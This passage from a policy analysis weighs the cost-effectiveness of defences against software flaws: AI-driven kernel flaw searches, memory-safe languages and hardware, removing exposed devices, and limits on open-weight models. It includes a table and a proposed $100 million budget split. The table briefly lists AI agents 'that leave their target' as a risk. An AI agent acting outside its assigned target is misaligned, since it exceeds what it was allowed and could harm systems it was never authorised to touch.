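Two facts about these flaws weaken the estimate. An attacker needs an account on the machine to use any of them, so removing one does not stop a break-in from outside. The October run also found more than five times as many flaws as the July run, even though developers spent the three months in between fixing the kernel, so an attacker who loses one flaw can probably find another.

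*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an early attempt to answer that question with data, cites an argument that testing large systems soon brings diminishing returns once the obvious bugs are gone. AI has clearly delayed that point for Linux. But removing a flaw may help most where few remain. OpenAI also ran its system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's bounty program for a hardened kernel with less exposed code. It found 21 such flaws for $32,936, or $1,568 each, according to Help Net Security. The program had accepted only 26 in 2026, so fixing 21 could remove a large share of the flaws available to attackers.

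### Measures that remove a whole class of flaw

Safer languages, hardware and the removal of devices prevent attacks without anyone having to find each flaw. For these measures, the formula becomes

attacked flaws prevented = flaws blocked per year × years × share of systems protected × p × (1 − s)

where s is the share of cases in which attackers would succeed with another kind of flaw. Leakage is close to zero because there is no patch to study.

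**Languages.** The Great Refactor's savings estimate implies about 70,000 memory errors, of which attackers would use 0.5 percent, or 350. A $100 million budget would therefore cost $286,000 for each flaw prevented that attackers would have used. Allowing for the smaller number of flaws in old code raises the figure to between $1 million and $2.1 million, and it doubles if only half of users adopt the new versions. The cost is similar to that of the Linux search, but the fixed code is more certain to stay fixed.

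**Hardware.** Suppose a buyer wants 100,000 pump controllers that will run for 20 years, and their operating system would have 20 serious flaws a year. CHERI would stop about 35 percent of these, the share found for operating system kernels, or 140 in total. With p at 1 percent, 1.4 of those 140 would have been attacked, and preventing that is worth $6.7 million at $4.8 million each. The buyer could justify paying up to about $67 more per controller, less the cost of adapting the software. The fleet and the number of flaws are invented, but a buyer can substitute real figures and compare the result with a supplier's quote.

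**Removing devices** is easier to assess by counting attacks than by counting flaws. The utility with 40 exposed devices could cut its days of exposure by 97 percent with two well-kept gateways. Suppose the gateways cost $20,000 in the first year and each exposed device has a 1 percent chance of a successful attack per year. The gateways would then prevent about 0.39 attacks that year, at roughly $52,000 each. These inputs are also invented. An attack on one utility does less harm than a flaw that affects thousands of networks, so this cost is not directly comparable with those above.

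### Measures that buy time

Early access and limits on open-weight models prevent nothing unless defenders use the delay. For these measures, F is therefore the number of extra flaws that defenders fix before attackers catch up, and i is the share of systems that update by then.

For Project Glasswing, Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month at 13 firms, or about 2,800 in six months. If p is 1 percent and half the systems update, those disclosures prevent attacks on about 14 flaws. If the whole $100 million in credits had gone to this work, preventing the attacks would have cost about $7 million per flaw.

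The true cost could be much lower, because the credits covered many other organizations and the firms had found flaws they had not yet published. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out staff time and some firms would have found the same flaws with older models. It would also be hard to confirm the 14 by counting attacks, because attackers use about 6.5 of these firms' newly disclosed flaws every month and the fall of 14 would be spread over several years.

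Most of the loss from limiting open-weight models falls on defenders who would have used them. Suppose a limit adds three months to the lead, as a rule binding only Chinese developers did in the earlier example, and defenders fix 500 extra serious flaws in each of those months. On the same assumptions, the delay prevents attacks on 7.5 flaws, which is worth $36 million. The limit is worthwhile if defenders everywhere lose less than that by waiting three months for a better free model, but nobody appears to have measured this loss.

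### All the measures in one table

The table draws on the evidence in earlier sections. "Years to effect" means the time until a measure protects a substantial number of systems.

| Measure | Cost | Who pays | Reach | Lead time | Conversion | Leakage | Years to effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing | AI companies, members | Widely used products | About 4–7 months | Good at large makers, unknown among users | Stolen or misused accounts | Under 1 | Fair: one study with a comparison group |
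| AI agents and subsidies | From about $1,300 a flaw, before repair | AI companies, users | Any code the owner can search | Short, since attackers can run similar searches | Low without staff | Agents that leave their target | Under 1 | Mostly company figures |
| Repair of open-source code | About $3,000 a fix (assumed) | Foundations, governments, AI companies | Very wide | None of its own | 12–23% patched in two large efforts | Public fixes show where flaws were | Under 1 | Good on fixes, poor on attacks |
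| Memory-safe languages | Little extra for new code, about $1 a line to translate | Software makers, funders | New or translated code | Lasting | High once users switch | Almost none | 2–6 | Good on flaws, from one company |
| Memory-safe hardware | No public total | Device makers, buyers | New devices | Lasting, though experts can find gaps | High where protection is on | Almost none | 4–20 | Fair: reviews of past flaws |
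| Duties on makers | No public total | Makers, then customers | Most connected products in the EU | None | High for default settings, uncertain for updates | Reports of unfixed flaws could leak | 1–10 | None yet on results |
| Removal of exposed devices | Equipment and staff time | Owners | Devices that owners know about | Not needed | Nearly complete once done | None | Under 1 to 2 | Fair: faster fixes at US agencies, few counts of attacks |
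| Limits on open-weight models | Lost use by defenders | Developers, defenders | Attackers who rely on open models | 0–6 months added | None by itself | None | Under 1 | Good on the gap, none on harm |
| National strategies | $40 million for one US health program | Taxpayers | Depends on the measures funded | Up to 30 days | Depends on staff | Stored reports of unfixed flaws | 1–3 | Little |

No measure does well in every column. Most of the fast ones depend on somebody installing a fix. Those that don't need a fix take years, except for removing devices from the open internet, which works only for equipment whose owners can do without an open connection.

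### Published estimates

Nobody appears to have ranked these measures by cost-effectiveness. The two most specific estimates come from people with a stake in the result, and they measure different things.

| Estimate | Claimed value per dollar | What the value is | Value per dollar after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Refactor | $20 | Incidents and repairs avoided | $2.50 to $5.50 |
| OpenAI's Linux run | $16 to $55 | What contests have paid for similar exploits | About $5 |

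The correction to the first estimate assumes fewer flaws in old code. The second uses the realistic Linux case above, where spending $3 million prevents about three incidents costing $4.8 million each.

OpenAI's figure is the weaker guide to social value. Contest prizes for such exploits reflect scarcity, and the price would collapse if someone offered 948 for sale at once. A bounty is also only what one buyer will pay for an exploit, which may be far from the harm an attack would do. After the corrections, the two projects look about equally good, and the uncertainty in p is far larger than the difference between them.

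### Splitting $100 million

Suppose a foundation or government has $100 million to spend. An optimist might set p at 5 percent and installation at 80 percent, and expect attackers to have few easy alternatives, while a skeptic might set p at 0.2 percent and installation at 30 percent, and expect attackers to switch often.

| Use of the money | Optimistic split | Skeptical split |
|---|---|---|
| AI searches for flaws | $15 million | $0 |
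| Paid maintainers, triage and patches | $30 million | $15 million |
| Translating exposed code into Rust | $25 million | $15 million |
| Disconnecting and replacing devices at small operators | $15 million | $55 million |
| Adapting software to memory-safe hardware, and testing it | $10 million | $5 million |
| Measuring installation and attacks | $5 million | $10 million |

Neither split includes early access, which AI companies already pay for, or limits on open-weight models, which depend more on agreements than on grants. Duties on makers need legislation, but a regulator could use the money in the last row to pay for inspections.

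In the optimistic split, $15 million buys about 11,700 findings at October's price, and $30 million pays to repair 10,000 of them. The two amounts need to stay roughly in balance. Under the optimist's assumptions, the repairs would fix 400 flaws that would otherwise be attacked, at about $110,000 each, before allowing for flaws that others would have fixed anyway.

The skeptic would spend nothing on searching for flaws because many already found still need fixing. By November, about 4,500 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had no known fix, and $15 million would pay for about 5,000 repairs. By the skeptic's estimates, those repairs would prevent attacks on only three flaws, at $5 million each. That roughly breaks even, and the repairs are worth funding mainly because a flaw in a shared library can cause far more than one incident.

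Most of the skeptic's money therefore goes to small operators. With $55 million, the skeptic could put $20,000 gateways in front of 2,750 utilities or clinics like the one in the example. Even if each device were only a tenth as likely to be attacked as the example assumes, preventing one attack would cost about $520,000. Operators may neglect the gateways, so the grants should pay for someone to patch them.

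A funder who can't decide between the two splits could first commit the money they have in common. Both include at least $15 million for repair, $15 million for translation, $15 million for small operators, $5 million for hardware and $5 million for measurement, which comes to $55 million. The funder could hold back the other $45 million for a year. By then, searches will probably be cheaper, and the measurements will show how many systems installed the first fixes within 30 days. If the share is near 80 percent, more search and repair makes sense. If it is near 30 percent, the money should go to taking more devices off the internet.
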